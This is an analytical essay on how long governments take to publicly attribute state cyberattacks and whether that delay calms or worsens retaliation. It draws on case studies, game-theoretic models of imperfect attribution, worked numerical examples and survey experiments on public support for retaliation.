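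Lee tested three common explanations of the timing: relations between the United States and the accused country, American domestic politics, and whether a private company had already named the attacker. None had a systematic effect. This is the best available evidence against the idea that the White House times accusations to suit its diplomacy, or that a company's report forces it to make one.

Political influences can matter without showing a pattern across the whole set, because the same influence can strongly speed up one attribution and slow down another. The data also include only attributions that the government made. If politics mostly determines whether officials name an attacker at all, a study of when they did so would miss its effect.

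Lee's two case studies suggest that the delay depends partly on factors specific to the agencies. In Operation Ababil, hackers carried out denial-of-service attacks on American banks from the autumn of 2012. A US senator was the first to blame Iran openly, and in January 2013 the New York Times reported that officials held Iranians responsible. Criminal charges came only in March 2016, about three and a half years after the attacks began, against people at two companies that worked for the Iranian government. Bateman cites research by Tim Maurer and Garrett Hinck, who found that prosecutors acted largely because the big banks demanded some public response. Domestic pressure therefore seems to have shaped this case, though not necessarily others.

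The other case is Dragonfly 2.0, a Russian campaign against energy companies. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI blamed the Russian government in a technical alert in March 2018 and dated the activity to at least March 2016. Alerts are meant to help other companies find the same intruders on their networks, so the agencies had a reason to publish before anyone could bring charges. If the same facts had gone to prosecutors first, the public might have waited longer, as it did with Ababil.

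### Three days and 75 days in Ukraine

On 15 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, a denial-of-service attack hit Ukraine's defence ministry and state-owned banks. Three days later Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cyber official, blamed Russia's GRU. Britain did the same that day, according to CyberScoop's *White House attributes Ukraine DDoS incidents to Russia's GRU*. Neuberger called the speed "very unusual" in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022).

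Several of the usual obstacles were missing. Everyone could see the attack as it happened, so there was no dwell time. American agencies recognised the source because they already associated the infrastructure with the GRU. They had been preparing for Russian cyberattacks since November, and had shared the underlying intelligence with Ukraine and European partners. Neuberger also didn't have to wait for a punishment to go with the accusation, since the administration was saving its sanctions package for an invasion.

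She also explained the hurry by saying that Russia "counts on a long process of attribution" so that it can continue its activity in the meantime. RFE/RL's *U.S., U.K. Say Russian Government Responsible For Cyberattack On Ukraine* reports that the troop build-up made the matter urgent. It is unclear whether the speed helped, because Russia invaded six days later and the cyberattack had done little harm anyway.

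On the morning of 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used and the American company Viasat owned. Kuehn (2023) dates the American attribution to 10 May, 75 days later. Britain and the EU also blamed Russia that day.

No official has explained why this took 25 times as long as the February case, but the steps above suggest some reasons. Investigators had to work out how the attackers had reached the modems and what had broken them, which is harder than tracing a flood of traffic to a familiar source. The EU statement needed the agreement of 27 governments. Before the invasion, an accusation could also warn the public about what Russia was preparing, but by May the West had already imposed heavy sanctions and did not need to attribute a cyberattack to decide how to treat Russia. Even so, 75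 days was quicker than the eight months it took to attribute NotPetya, another Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to other countries.

### Political timing and elapsed time

In *Time*, Clement Guitton argues that timing matters in national security cases because outside circumstances influence the decision to attribute, not because of how much time has passed. The public expects its government to react to sabotage, but after quiet espionage the politically suitable moment to name the attacker may never come. He concludes that efforts to shorten attribution overrate the technical side. Sharma (2018), reviewing Guitton's book *Inside the Enemy's Computer*, summarises a stronger version of the claim, in which the standard of evidence itself shifts with the victim's relations with the suspect, and the will to act matters more than the proof.

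The contrast between the two Ukrainian cases fits this argument, as does the OPCW attempt, where the Dutch knew the culprits on the day and still waited. Cloud Hopper and the early months of NotPetya fit it less well, because investigators lacked evidence that political will could not have supplied. Lee's results seem to contradict it directly, because the factors she found to have no systematic effect include bilateral relations and domestic politics, the political circumstances one would think of first. The two can be reconciled if circumstances matter in ways too particular to show up as a pattern. But that would make Guitton's claim hard to test, because almost any date can be explained afterwards by something that was happening at the time.

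The dates when governments privately attribute attacks would settle more of the dispute, but governments rarely publish them. A rough date exists for WannaCry, which was attributed with moderate confidence in June but not publicly until December. This suggests that most of the delay was a choice. In such cases, better forensic tools, including AI ones, would help governments become certain sooner but would not necessarily speed up the announcement.

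Official attributions made in 2025 were not clearly faster than earlier ones. Germany blamed APT28 for the air traffic control breach within 16 months, compared with five years for the Bundestag hack, but the Czech attribution that year took at least 29 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) covers only a selection of attacks by foreign actors up to 2025, so it cannot show whether attribution has typically become faster.

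## Theories of how delay affects retaliation

Governments rarely reveal what they would have done if they had identified the culprit sooner, so the debate over whether delay calms a dispute is mostly theoretical. People on opposite sides of the debate often mean different parts of the delay or different kinds of dispute.

### The breathing-room argument

Officials have warned for decades that a cyberattack could start a war, but none has so far. Erica and Shawn Lonergan (2023) try to explain why in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. They define escalation as a change that makes war more likely or, once fighting has begun, more severe. Sanctions don't count as escalation, nor do a few small hacks in reply to a hack.

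They trace the calm to four features of cyber operations. Attackers work in secret and can plausibly deny what they did. Serious operations take a lot of planning and may not work when needed. The damage is usually limited. Governments also get so much intelligence from their access to foreign networks that they may not want to risk losing that access by attacking.

Slow attribution matters because it prolongs secrecy. The Lonergans argue that secrecy and deniability can create "breathing room" and give leaders a chance to respond more calmly. Erica Lonergan repeated the claim in Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a collection of expert views, writing that ambiguity can give crises room to end short of war. The Lonergans' main example is NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage but led to little more than public blame and limited sanctions for Russia.

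The absence of cyber wars can't show that delay helps prevent them, because each of the four explanations could account for it. If an attack does little damage, for example, the victim has little reason to go to war over it, whether attribution takes a day or a year. The Lonergans had explained the absence of cyber wars in a 2019 article without relying on attribution. As Healey and Jervis (2020) summarise it in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, that article pointed to tools that aren't ready when a crisis comes, weak and uncertain effects, the drawback of revealing a vulnerability, and a lack of suitable military responses.

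The Lonergans also exclude espionage from offensive operations, which they define as operations that disrupt or damage something. They treat it as a separate activity that states tacitly accept. But the longest attribution lags occur in espionage cases. When a government reacts mildly to a spying campaign that it took two years to attribute, the delay may have had nothing to do with the mild reaction.

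### Four mechanisms behind the claim

Delay can provide breathing room only after an intrusion is discovered, because before then nobody is under pressure to avenge it. For SolarWinds, about five months of the lag came after discovery. Delay could have eased tensions in several ways during those months, and they don't all depend on the same stretch of time.

Delayed attribution may reduce the pressure on leaders to retaliate quickly, because they can't strike back without knowing who attacked, and the public can't reasonably demand that they do. This effect lasts only until the government privately identifies the attacker, which may have taken a few weeks in the SolarWinds case. It also depends on the urgency coming from the attack itself and not from a wider confrontation.

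Public attention may fade before the government publicly attributes an attack, even if the government has no doubt who was responsible. People who were angry about a hack in December may have stopped thinking about it by April. But attention can also grow. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) describe mounting public pressure after the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. They think this pressure led the United States to blame Russia publicly, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have much effect on the Russians.

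During a delay, investigators may find more evidence and drop a wrong suspect, which makes any retaliation more likely to hit the right target. The retaliation won't necessarily be milder, because a government that has become certain who attacked it may hit harder than it would have dared to on a hunch.

Delaying public attribution may give diplomats time to talk privately. Unlike the other effects of delay, this one requires the victim to know the culprit already, because it can't bargain with an unknown party. A government can therefore choose to stay silent for this purpose even if attribution is instant. Edwards and colleagues give two examples from outside cyberspace in which the victim could tell at once who was responsible. Syria did not blame Israel when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility it was building, and Japan did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to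 force the release of a detained fishing captain.

### Whether the calm would survive a crisis

The Lonergans acknowledge that the great majority of cyber operations have happened during ordinary rivalry, below the level of armed conflict. Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thinks we can learn very little about crises from such cases. His objection applies to the Lonergans, though he raised it in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2021) against two other scholars, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. They had written in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) that cyber operations tend to offer great powers "escalatory offramps".

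Fischerkeller, following earlier scholars, defines a crisis as a confrontation in which leaders see vital interests at stake, a higher chance of war and little time to act. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had any experience of cyber operations during such a crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. One study he cites found that only 23% of militarized disputes between states included a crisis. He found none in the cyber disputes that Valeriano, Jensen and a colleague had compiled.

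He also gives reasons to expect crises to go worse. States have few shared understandings about which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis, so one side may take a step it considers modest and the other considers an act of war. Effects can spread by accident, because target systems are complicated, civilian and military networks overlap, and local damage can cascade. In a crisis, leaders are also suspicious of events they would treat as accidents in calmer times.

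If part of an American port's network failed during a standoff with China over Taiwan, analysts might need three months to establish the cause, but leaders would suspect China within the hour because of the standoff. In *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, Fischerkeller discusses a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spills over into NATO countries. He thinks those countries might treat it as a costly accident outside a crisis, but that NATO would be more inclined to invoke Article 5, its collective defence clause, during a crisis with Russia.

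The Lonergans respond to the worry that escalation simply hasn't happened yet by arguing that states use offensive cyber tools constantly, so decades of incidents without escalation should count for something. Nuclear deterrence is harder to judge because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022), Erica Lonergan added that the war in Ukraine had reinforced the record of cyber incidents without escalation. I don't think this answers Fischerkeller's point, since even a large number of incidents doesn't help if none of them happened in the kind of crisis he means. The war in Ukraine doesn't help either, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war and were not nuclear-armed peers.

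 Fischerkeller hasn't established the opposite claim either. His case that cyber operations make crises more dangerous rests on deduction and on wargames.

The Lonergans do expect more danger once fighting has begun, and wherever cyber operations affect the computers that control nuclear or conventional weapons.

Healey and Jervis come closer to combining the two positions. They describe themselves as normally pessimists, but they agree that cyber operations have so far released pressure. In June 2019, for example, President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran at the last minute and allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. They think this effect depends on the relatively peaceful conditions since the end of the Cold War. They expect it to reverse in an acute crisis, because there are more chances for provocation and mistakes, and each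 side's moves push the other to go further.

Doubt about responsibility gives leaders a reason to wait in peacetime, but its effect could reverse in the same way in a crisis. A government that finds an intruder in its military network during a crisis may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and may fear that it has no time to find out. Senior American intelligence and military officials told Congress in 2017 that in a future crisis both sides would have an incentive to strike first. If they are right, slow attribution gives leaders time to deliberate only when they don't fear an imminent attack.

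### Retaliation that arrives out of sequence

Delay might also do harm outside a crisis by making retaliation hard to recognise. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, borrow two ideas from control theory, the study of systems that respond to their own effects. Feedback lag is the time between a signal and the system's response. In cyber conflict, it includes the time taken to detect an attack, attribute it and decide how to respond. Feedback gain is the size of the response relative to the signal.

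Healey and Singh argue that a long lag makes it hard to know what effect a move is having. A government that has imposed sanctions might see no change for months, decide they were too weak and add more before the original ones had time to work. A state may also be attacked in reply to something it did long ago and never considered serious. It would then think the attack was unprovoked and might retaliate. Healey and Singh conclude that longer lags and larger gains make full-blown war more likely, which contradicts the claim that delay provides breathing room.

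Simple arithmetic suggests that gain, the size of each answer relative to the attack it answers, matters more than lag, as they suspect. An exchange that starts at 8 shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 if each side answers with half of what it received, and grows to 12, 18 and 27 if each answers with one and a half times as much. That growth takes three weeks if each answer takes a week, and 15 months if each takes five months. In this example, a longer lag slows the escalation and leaves more time to stop it. Lag worsens the exchange only if the confusion it causes makes the answers larger or directs them at the wrong target.

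The confusion is easier to avoid when a government retaliates openly. In April 2021 the United States published its reasons for sanctioning Russia, and Biden had warned Putin beforehand. Confusion is more likely when retaliation is covert, because it comes without an explanation.

Healey and Jervis point out that delayed responses may not match particular incidents. A government may catch a rival doing two things and suspect it of a third, then respond with several measures, including one it had previously held back. Pairing each attack with a retaliation would miss such responses, so they look at the long-term trend. The American military's central cyber force had about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and other countries built their own. Operations also grew bolder. Foreign hackers broke into the 2008 American presidential campaigns to collect intelligence,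 while in 2016 Russia released what it stole.

Part of this growth surely reflects the spread of computers. Healey and Jervis reply that technically similar attacks became more aggressive and that the people involved repeatedly blamed each other's audacity. But the effect of delay can't be isolated from this trend, because every government in it attributed attacks slowly throughout.

### The case against late punishment

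The more familiar objection to slow attribution is that it weakens deterrence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that a threat to punish requires knowing whom to punish. The threat of late punishment also deters less, because the attacker keeps whatever it gained in the meantime, and by the time the evidence is ready a different government with other priorities may be in office.

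The lawyer Kurt Sanger describes an extreme version in *Assumptions and hypotheticals*. If governments can't attribute individual operations, he writes, an attacker only has to fear that somebody will eventually connect all of them. Sanger expects this remote risk to matter less to the attacker than the rewards of continuing.

Delay weakens deterrence if it brings no new evidence, but better evidence can offset some of this effect. In a hypothetical case, an attacker expects to gain 10 from an operation and to lose 15 if punished. It thinks the victim has an 80% chance of identifying it, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 15 = 12 and it holds back. If a year's delay makes the punishment weigh only three quarters as much, the expected loss falls to 9 and the attacker goes ahead. But if the victim uses that year to raise its chance of identifying the attacker to 95%, the expected loss is 0.95 ×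 15 × 0.75, or about 10.7, and the attacker holds back.

The Lonergans reply that deterrence fits cyberspace badly. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody uses the weapons, but states use cyber tools every day. If faster punishment wouldn't stop most operations, delaying it loses little deterrence. Anne Neuberger's remark that Russia counts on attribution taking a long time suggests that delay does matter, though this is an American official's interpretation of Russian motives.

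Justin Key Canfil, another contributor to the collection, doubts that uncertainty protects attackers much. Governments have become more willing to accuse a state publicly, even when it used hired hackers, and in his view their suspicion is evidence enough. An attacker who agrees with him would expect some consequences well before the formal announcement. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) argue in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* that a victim can deter without perfect attribution. They model a defender who can signal its ability to retaliate but can only imperfectly identify attackers. In some outcomes the signals deter attacks, while in another they encourage more attacks but still leave the defender better off.

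Fading anger is a benefit in the breathing-room argument and a cost in this one. Both arguments can be right, because a government that drops a grievance may avoid a confrontation this year but invite another attack next year.

### How one suspect shields another

Attackers also benefit when there are other plausible suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this with several potential attackers and one defender. First, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal (evidence that points to one party or another with some probability) and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

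The signal may suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real one or point to the wrong party. An attacker gains something from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses something when someone attacks it. It gets *y* if it retaliates against the guilty party and *y* − 1 if it retaliates against an innocent one.

If *y* = 0.2 and the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *p*, retaliation is worth 0.2*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.8. The defender therefore retaliates only if it is more than 80% sure the suspect is guilty.

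Suppose A and B are rivals, and the evidence is nine times as likely to appear if B was responsible as if A was. If both attack equally often, the odds that B was responsible are 9 to 1, so the defender is 90% sure and retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the same evidence gives odds of only 9 to 3, so the defender is 75% sure and does not retaliate. B can then attack more with less risk of retaliation. As B does so, the defender suspects A a little less, so A attacks more too.

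Baliga and colleagues prove that this process has a single equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often each party attacks relative to the others, so if everyone doubled their attacks, the evidence would point to B as strongly as before. They apply the same reasoning to the 2018 Winter Olympics, when Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect after the attack on Sony.

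In this model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the culprits are especially hard to identify, and so can seeking too much certainty. Suppose the defender is 85% sure who attacked and would retaliate. If it investigates further, half the time it becomes 95% sure and still retaliates, and half the time it becomes only 75% sure and holds back. Out of 100 such cases, it now spares 50 suspects, of whom about 37 are guilty, so 44% of the guilty attackers it would have punished now escape. The defender gains very little from sparing these suspects, since retaliating at 75% would have lowered its payoff by just 0.05 on average.

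This drawback of gathering more evidence is unrelated to delay. According to Baliga and colleagues, a defender who could commit to a retaliation policy in advance would deter more attacks, but it shouldn't promise to retaliate more after every signal, because some signals are too likely to be wrong.

### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues ask instead whether naming the attacker will hurt it. In their model, the blame game, an attacker A chooses whether to attack a victim B. If A attacks, it gains *G*, and B then chooses whether to blame it. A may be vulnerable to blame, because B can hit back or because exposure would be damaging. If A is vulnerable and B blames it, A loses *l* and B gains *g*. If A isn't vulnerable, blame has no effect on it, and B suffers a loss for making an empty accusation. B may or may not know whether A is vulnerable.

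A victim that stays quiet also suffers consequences, such as public outcry, and these are worse if the victim is known to be well informed.

Suppose the victim, B, doesn't know whether A is vulnerable and puts the chance at *v*. Blaming A is worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, where *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable A and *C* is the loss from an empty accusation. Silence is worth −*n*, where *n* is the loss from inaction. B does better to blame A when *v* exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). If *g* is 1, *C* is 4 and there is no outcry, B needs to be 80% sure. If outcry raises *n* to 1, the threshold falls to 60%. As attention fades and *n* falls back towards zero, B needs more confidence before it blames A.

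For the attacker, the model gives these results:

- An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's attribution is.
- A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim attacks only if *G* is greater than *l*.
- A vulnerable attacker facing an unsure victim holds back only if it thinks the chance that the victim is in fact well informed is above *G*/*l*. With a gain of 2 and a possible loss of 5, that is 40%.

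It can therefore be rational for a victim to tolerate an attack and say nothing, if it knows that blame won't hurt the attacker and that an empty accusation would do it more harm than silence. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, because knowing more doesn't give it a way to hurt the attacker. However, they find that a state much worse at attribution than its rival can expect to be a victim, and might decide to attack first. A third party can also disrupt peace between A and B. If B wrongly blames A for the third party's attack, A may have reason to attack B.

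Neither model represents time explicitly. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender sees one signal and then decides how to respond. In Edwards and colleagues' model, the costs of a single round include future consequences. The results depend on uncertainty about who attacked in the first model and about whether blame will work in the second. Delay has no effect in either model unless it changes the evidence or the payoffs, but even a short delay could change the outcome if it resolves the uncertainty. Using these models to study delay therefore requires added assumptions about how evidence and payoffs change over time.

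### Striking now or waiting

A simple calculation adds those assumptions. A government suspects a state of an attack and is 85% sure. Punishing the guilty party is worth 1, and punishing an innocent one costs 4. These are the payoffs from the example with *y* = 0.2, multiplied by five, so the government again needs to be more than 80% sure. Punishing now is worth

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

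The government could instead investigate first, which will leave it either 95% or 20% sure. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average to the starting estimate of 85%. If *q* is the chance of ending at 95%, then 0.95*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) = 0.85, so *q* = 0.65/0.75, or about 87%.

Punishing a guilty state late is worth less than punishing it promptly. The table shows what punishing would be worth after each result if delay reduces the value of punishing a guilty state to 0.8 or to 0.4. The harm from punishing an innocent state stays at 4.

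| Result of the investigation | Chance | Late punishment worth 0.8 | Late punishment worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure | 87% | 0.76 − 0.20 = 0.56 | 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18 |
| 20% sure | 13% | 0.16 − 3.20 = −3.04 | 0.08 − 3.20 = −3.12 |

At 20% the government does nothing, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.87 × 0.56, or about 0.49, in the milder case, nearly twice as much as punishing now. In the harsher case waiting is worth 0.87 × 0.18, or about 0.16, so the government should have acted at once. Waiting and punishing now are worth the same when late punishment keeps about 51% of its value.

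Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes from sparing innocent suspects. In 100 such cases, prompt retaliation punishes 15 innocent states. The investigation clears about 11 of them, which saves about 0.43 per case. But it also lets about three guilty states go unpunished and delays punishment for the other guilty states.

The calculation also shows where the two views of delay differ. Someone who shares the Lonergans' view might say that late punishment keeps most of its value in peacetime because it isn't urgent. In Fischerkeller's crisis, leaders believe that acting late is worth almost nothing. People who worry that delay protects the attacker would also count the harm the attacker does during the investigation. In the milder case, waiting is ahead by only about 0.24, so any further harm worth more than that would make waiting the worse choice.

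In this model, a government that is already certain who attacked it gains nothing by waiting, because punishing now is worth 1 and punishing late is worth only 0.8. The Dutch, for example, already knew who the OPCW intruders were, so their six months of public silence need some other justification.

The numbers are invented and leave out what other potential attackers learn from seeing punishment delayed. They also depend on the assumption that investigation usually makes innocent suspects look more innocent.

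Planted evidence can make that assumption false. Suppose the 15 innocent states in every 100 cases are all victims of a false flag good enough to survive the investigation. The investigators' findings then can't separate the innocent from the guilty, so an accurate estimate of guilt stays at 85%. Late punishment is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.08, compared with 0.25 for acting at once, because waiting has delayed the punishment without making it more accurate. If the planted evidence passes every test, officials could mistakenly be 95% sure of guilt and expect 0.56, and they might choose a heavier punishment as a result.

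Waiting can be the worse choice even if some false flags fail. In the milder case, it becomes worse once planted evidence survives in about 55% of the cases where the investigation would otherwise have cleared an innocent state. Baliga and colleagues expect attackers to imitate rivals who are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute, so the planted evidence will tend to point to a state the victim already suspects.

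## Experiments on delay, anger and support for retaliation

The calculations above rest on guesses about how quickly a grievance fades and how much doubt a government will accept before it punishes someone. Survey experiments can put similar questions to the public. Researchers write descriptions of an invented attack that differ in one detail, randomly assign each person in a large group to read one, and ask how the government should respond. A clear difference between the groups' answers should then come from that detail.

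### Varying the timing of attribution

*Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) measured support for retaliation in a survey that varied the means of attack, the damage, and the certainty and timing of attribution. Other researchers had argued either that the means matter, so a hack provokes less anger than a bomb, or that only the damage matters. Hedgecock and Sukin thought both explanations missed covertness, which they split into how certain the attribution is and when it comes.

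The covertness of an attack had the largest effect on support for retaliation. People were less willing to retaliate when an attack had taken a long time to discover and when its attribution was uncertain. The scale of the attack made no detectable difference, and support for retaliation was high throughout.

This supports part of the breathing-room argument, because delay did reduce public support for punishment. It doesn't show that anger had cooled, though. Survey participants read about a long delay in a few seconds, whereas a citizen who hears about an attack in December and learns the culprit's name in April lives through the months between. Participants may have wanted less punishment because an old attack seemed less threatening, or because late punishment seemed pointless.

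The type of delay also matters. The breathing-room argument concerns the months after discovery, whereas a long discovery time is dwell time, the period when an intrusion goes unnoticed. People who care little about an intrusion that went unnoticed for a year might still be furious during a three-month investigation.

An experiment can in principle separate the effects of timing and certainty by assigning them independently. But Hedgecock and Sukin's main finding combines the two as covertness, so it doesn't establish how much of the drop in support comes from delay alone. In practice, the two also tend to affect support in opposite directions, because governments often wait to become more certain. The invented figures below show why this matters.

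| Support for retaliation | Officials are certain | Officials are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attribution | 60% | 48% |
| Late attribution | 52% | 40% |

Delay lowers support for retaliation by 8 points in both columns. But if a government is uncertain today and expects to be certain in three months, waiting would raise support from 48% to 52%. If delay lowered support by 15 points, the late and certain figure would be 45%, and waiting would reduce support. Slow attribution therefore calms the public only if delay lowers support by more than certainty raises it.

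Hedgecock's doctoral thesis, *Deciphering the implications of state-sponsored cyber operations for IR theory* (2021), includes a co-authored experiment on the same question that adds a third feature, whether people think the attacker meant to cause harm. Perceived intent could also change during a delay, since an intrusion that looks like sabotage in the first week may turn out to be espionage, or the reverse.

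### How certain the public wants officials to be

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, looked for how certain it must be who carried out an attack before Americans begin to support retaliation. They gave 2,025 people pairs of scenarios and asked which course of action they preferred. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the chance of escalation.

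Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) puts the threshold at about 60% certainty, but this varied with the suspected country. At 50% certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the country was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

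The 60% figure is lower than the 80% threshold in the earlier worked examples, where hitting an innocent country was four times as bad as punishing the guilty one was good. With a 60% threshold, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If people reason this way at all, the public worries much less about hitting the wrong country than the government in those examples did.

Public support for retaliation depends on who the suspect is, so doubt about who carried out an attack may not always delay that support. Suppose investigators are 50% sure in the first week and 90% sure after three months. Many people may support retaliation from the first week if the suspect is a rival, but the public may not support it until near the end of the three months if the suspect is an ally. Doubt would then restrain the public least in the disputes most likely to lead to war. Attackers who plant evidence pointing to the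 victim's existing enemy would benefit from the same bias.

An earlier experiment found no effect of certainty. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, recruited 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them read about a cyberattack by Russia. The researchers varied four details:

- The attack either moved money out of American banks or caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants.
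- It was smaller or larger, such as hundreds of people losing $3 billion or thousands losing $30 billion.
- Officials in the CIA and FBI thought Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.
- The assessment did or did not have support from both political parties.

People gave their views on gathering more information, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack in return, and airstrikes against Russia. Changing "probably" to "almost certainly" had no appreciable effect on their views of any of the four. Kreps and Das suggest that people may not distinguish between the two phrases, and they cite research in which some people gave "almost certainly" the lower probability. Another possible explanation is that most people take "probably" to mean more than 60%, which would put both versions above the 60% threshold.

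In the SolarWinds case, the agencies took from January to April to move from "likely" to "high confidence" in their attribution. Officials may have needed the greater confidence to defend sanctions, for example, but Kreps and Das's result suggests that the change in wording would have made little difference to the public.

Bipartisan agreement with the assessment did raise support for sanctions, a cyberattack or airstrikes, by about 6%. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, which also tested how endorsements affect Americans' confidence in attributions, found that opinion was polarised, particularly about the threat from Russia. A delay that gives the parties time to agree could therefore increase support for retaliation, while one in which politicians quarrel, as Pompeo and Trump did publicly in December 2020, could reduce it.

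### Deaths, scale and anger

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested the role of anger directly in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*. The study had 2,028 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel, 1,848 of them in the main experiment in October 2018. Some watched a professionally made television news report of a cyberattack that derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. Others watched a report of hackers stealing tens of millions of dollars from railway passengers' credit cards. Two more groups watched reports of conventional terrorist attacks with the same results, and a control group watched no report. In both cyberattack reports, the attacker was "as-yet-unidentified".

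Viewers then rated their anger, their anxiety and their support for cyber or missile strikes on military and civilian targets. Support was as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional one. It was lowest after the theft by hackers, about 0.4 points below the comparison group on a six-point scale.

However, people in the control group, who had seen no report, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had seen a report of a deadly attack. The researchers suspected that the control group was imagining a worst case, and a follow-up with 737 people confirmed this. The experiment is therefore better evidence that nonlethal cyberattacks prompt relatively little support for retaliation than that deadly ones raise support above its existing level.

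The researchers also tested why an attack makes people want to retaliate. They estimated how much an attack raises anger, how much anger raises support for strikes, and how much of the attack's effect passes through anger. They found evidence of an effect through anger, but not through anxiety or a sense of threat. For both cyber and conventional attacks, the effect through anger was small, at about 0.1 points on the six-point scale, but it was a substantial part of the total effect.

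People were angry even though they had no culprit to be angry with, so slow attribution may not delay public anger. Shandler and colleagues draw on research into displaced aggression, in which anger makes people more punitive in general, including towards groups that merely resemble the offender. If that happens after a cyberattack, people may direct their anger at whichever country or group seems the type to do it, before investigators finish. Anger may also make them more confident in that guess than the evidence warrants.

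Shandler and colleagues seem to contradict Hedgecock and Sukin, who found that an attack's scale had no effect. Part of the explanation may be that people respond strongly to whether anyone died, but weakly to how many died or how much money was lost. In Kreps and Das's experiment, attacks that killed people raised support for airstrikes by about 32%, but a larger attack of the same type raised it by only about 4%, which just missed statistical significance. An experiment could therefore find a large or small effect of damage depending on which kinds of damage it compares.

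The type of retaliation also matters. In Kreps and Das's experiment, deaths increased support for airstrikes but not for sanctions or a cyberattack in return. Shandler and colleagues dropped the diplomatic and economic options from their measure, leaving only cyber and missile strikes. A measure that included those options could hide an effect that appears only for military force.

Nationality may also account for some of the difference. The effects that Shandler and colleagues found came mainly from the British and Israeli respondents. Support among the Americans did not vary with the type of attack, so researchers who surveyed only Americans might well conclude that damage is irrelevant. But Kreps and Das's respondents, who also came from Mechanical Turk, reacted strongly to deaths. Their scenario involved hundreds or thousands of deaths and a nuclear meltdown rather than seven deaths in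 a train crash.

Researchers quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describe severity as a continuum without a clear threshold. They found that support for harsher responses rises nonlinearly as people judge an attack to be more severe, and that the public prefers cyber retaliation and supports escalation only under some conditions. The first finding concerns perceived severity, not the damage a researcher writes into a scenario. In Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave's experiment, *Hitting Back or Holding Back in Cyberspace* (2023), Americans were more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals. If investigators identify a hacker first and take months to link the hacker to a government, support for retaliation could therefore rise when they make that link.

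### Whether waiting cools anger

Shandler and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the news report, so they measured initial anger, not whether it would fade within a week. Economists have studied a simpler version of that question with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who turns down a small share gives up money to punish an unfair offer.

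In *Let me sleep on it*, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. Players who answered at once accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who had to wait accepted 60 to 80%.

*Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz, 2015) reports a large internet experiment in which a longer delay, of 24 hours, worked less reliably. Waiting reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes. Players dividing cash rejected unfair offers more often to begin with, and they still did so a day later. A cooling-off period may therefore fail when the wish to punish is strongest.

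These games resemble only one part of an attribution lag, the period when a government has privately attributed an attack and is choosing when to respond, as the Dutch did after the attempt on the OPCW. The player knows from the start who made the insulting offer and learns nothing new while waiting, unlike investigators who don't yet have a suspect. The player is also left alone during the wait, whereas after a real attack, newspapers and opposition politicians can renew the grievance at any time. A rejected offer ends the game, so players need not worry that the other side will hit back or that a lenient answer will invite another bad offer.

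### American opinion after SolarWinds

A survey taken during an actual delay avoids some of these problems. Between the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion and President Biden's inauguration, researchers asked 2,500 Americans which government response they most preferred. According to *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* in The National Interest, 42% chose offensive retaliation by cyber or physical means, 42% sanctions, 9% a public denunciation of Russia, and 6% no response.

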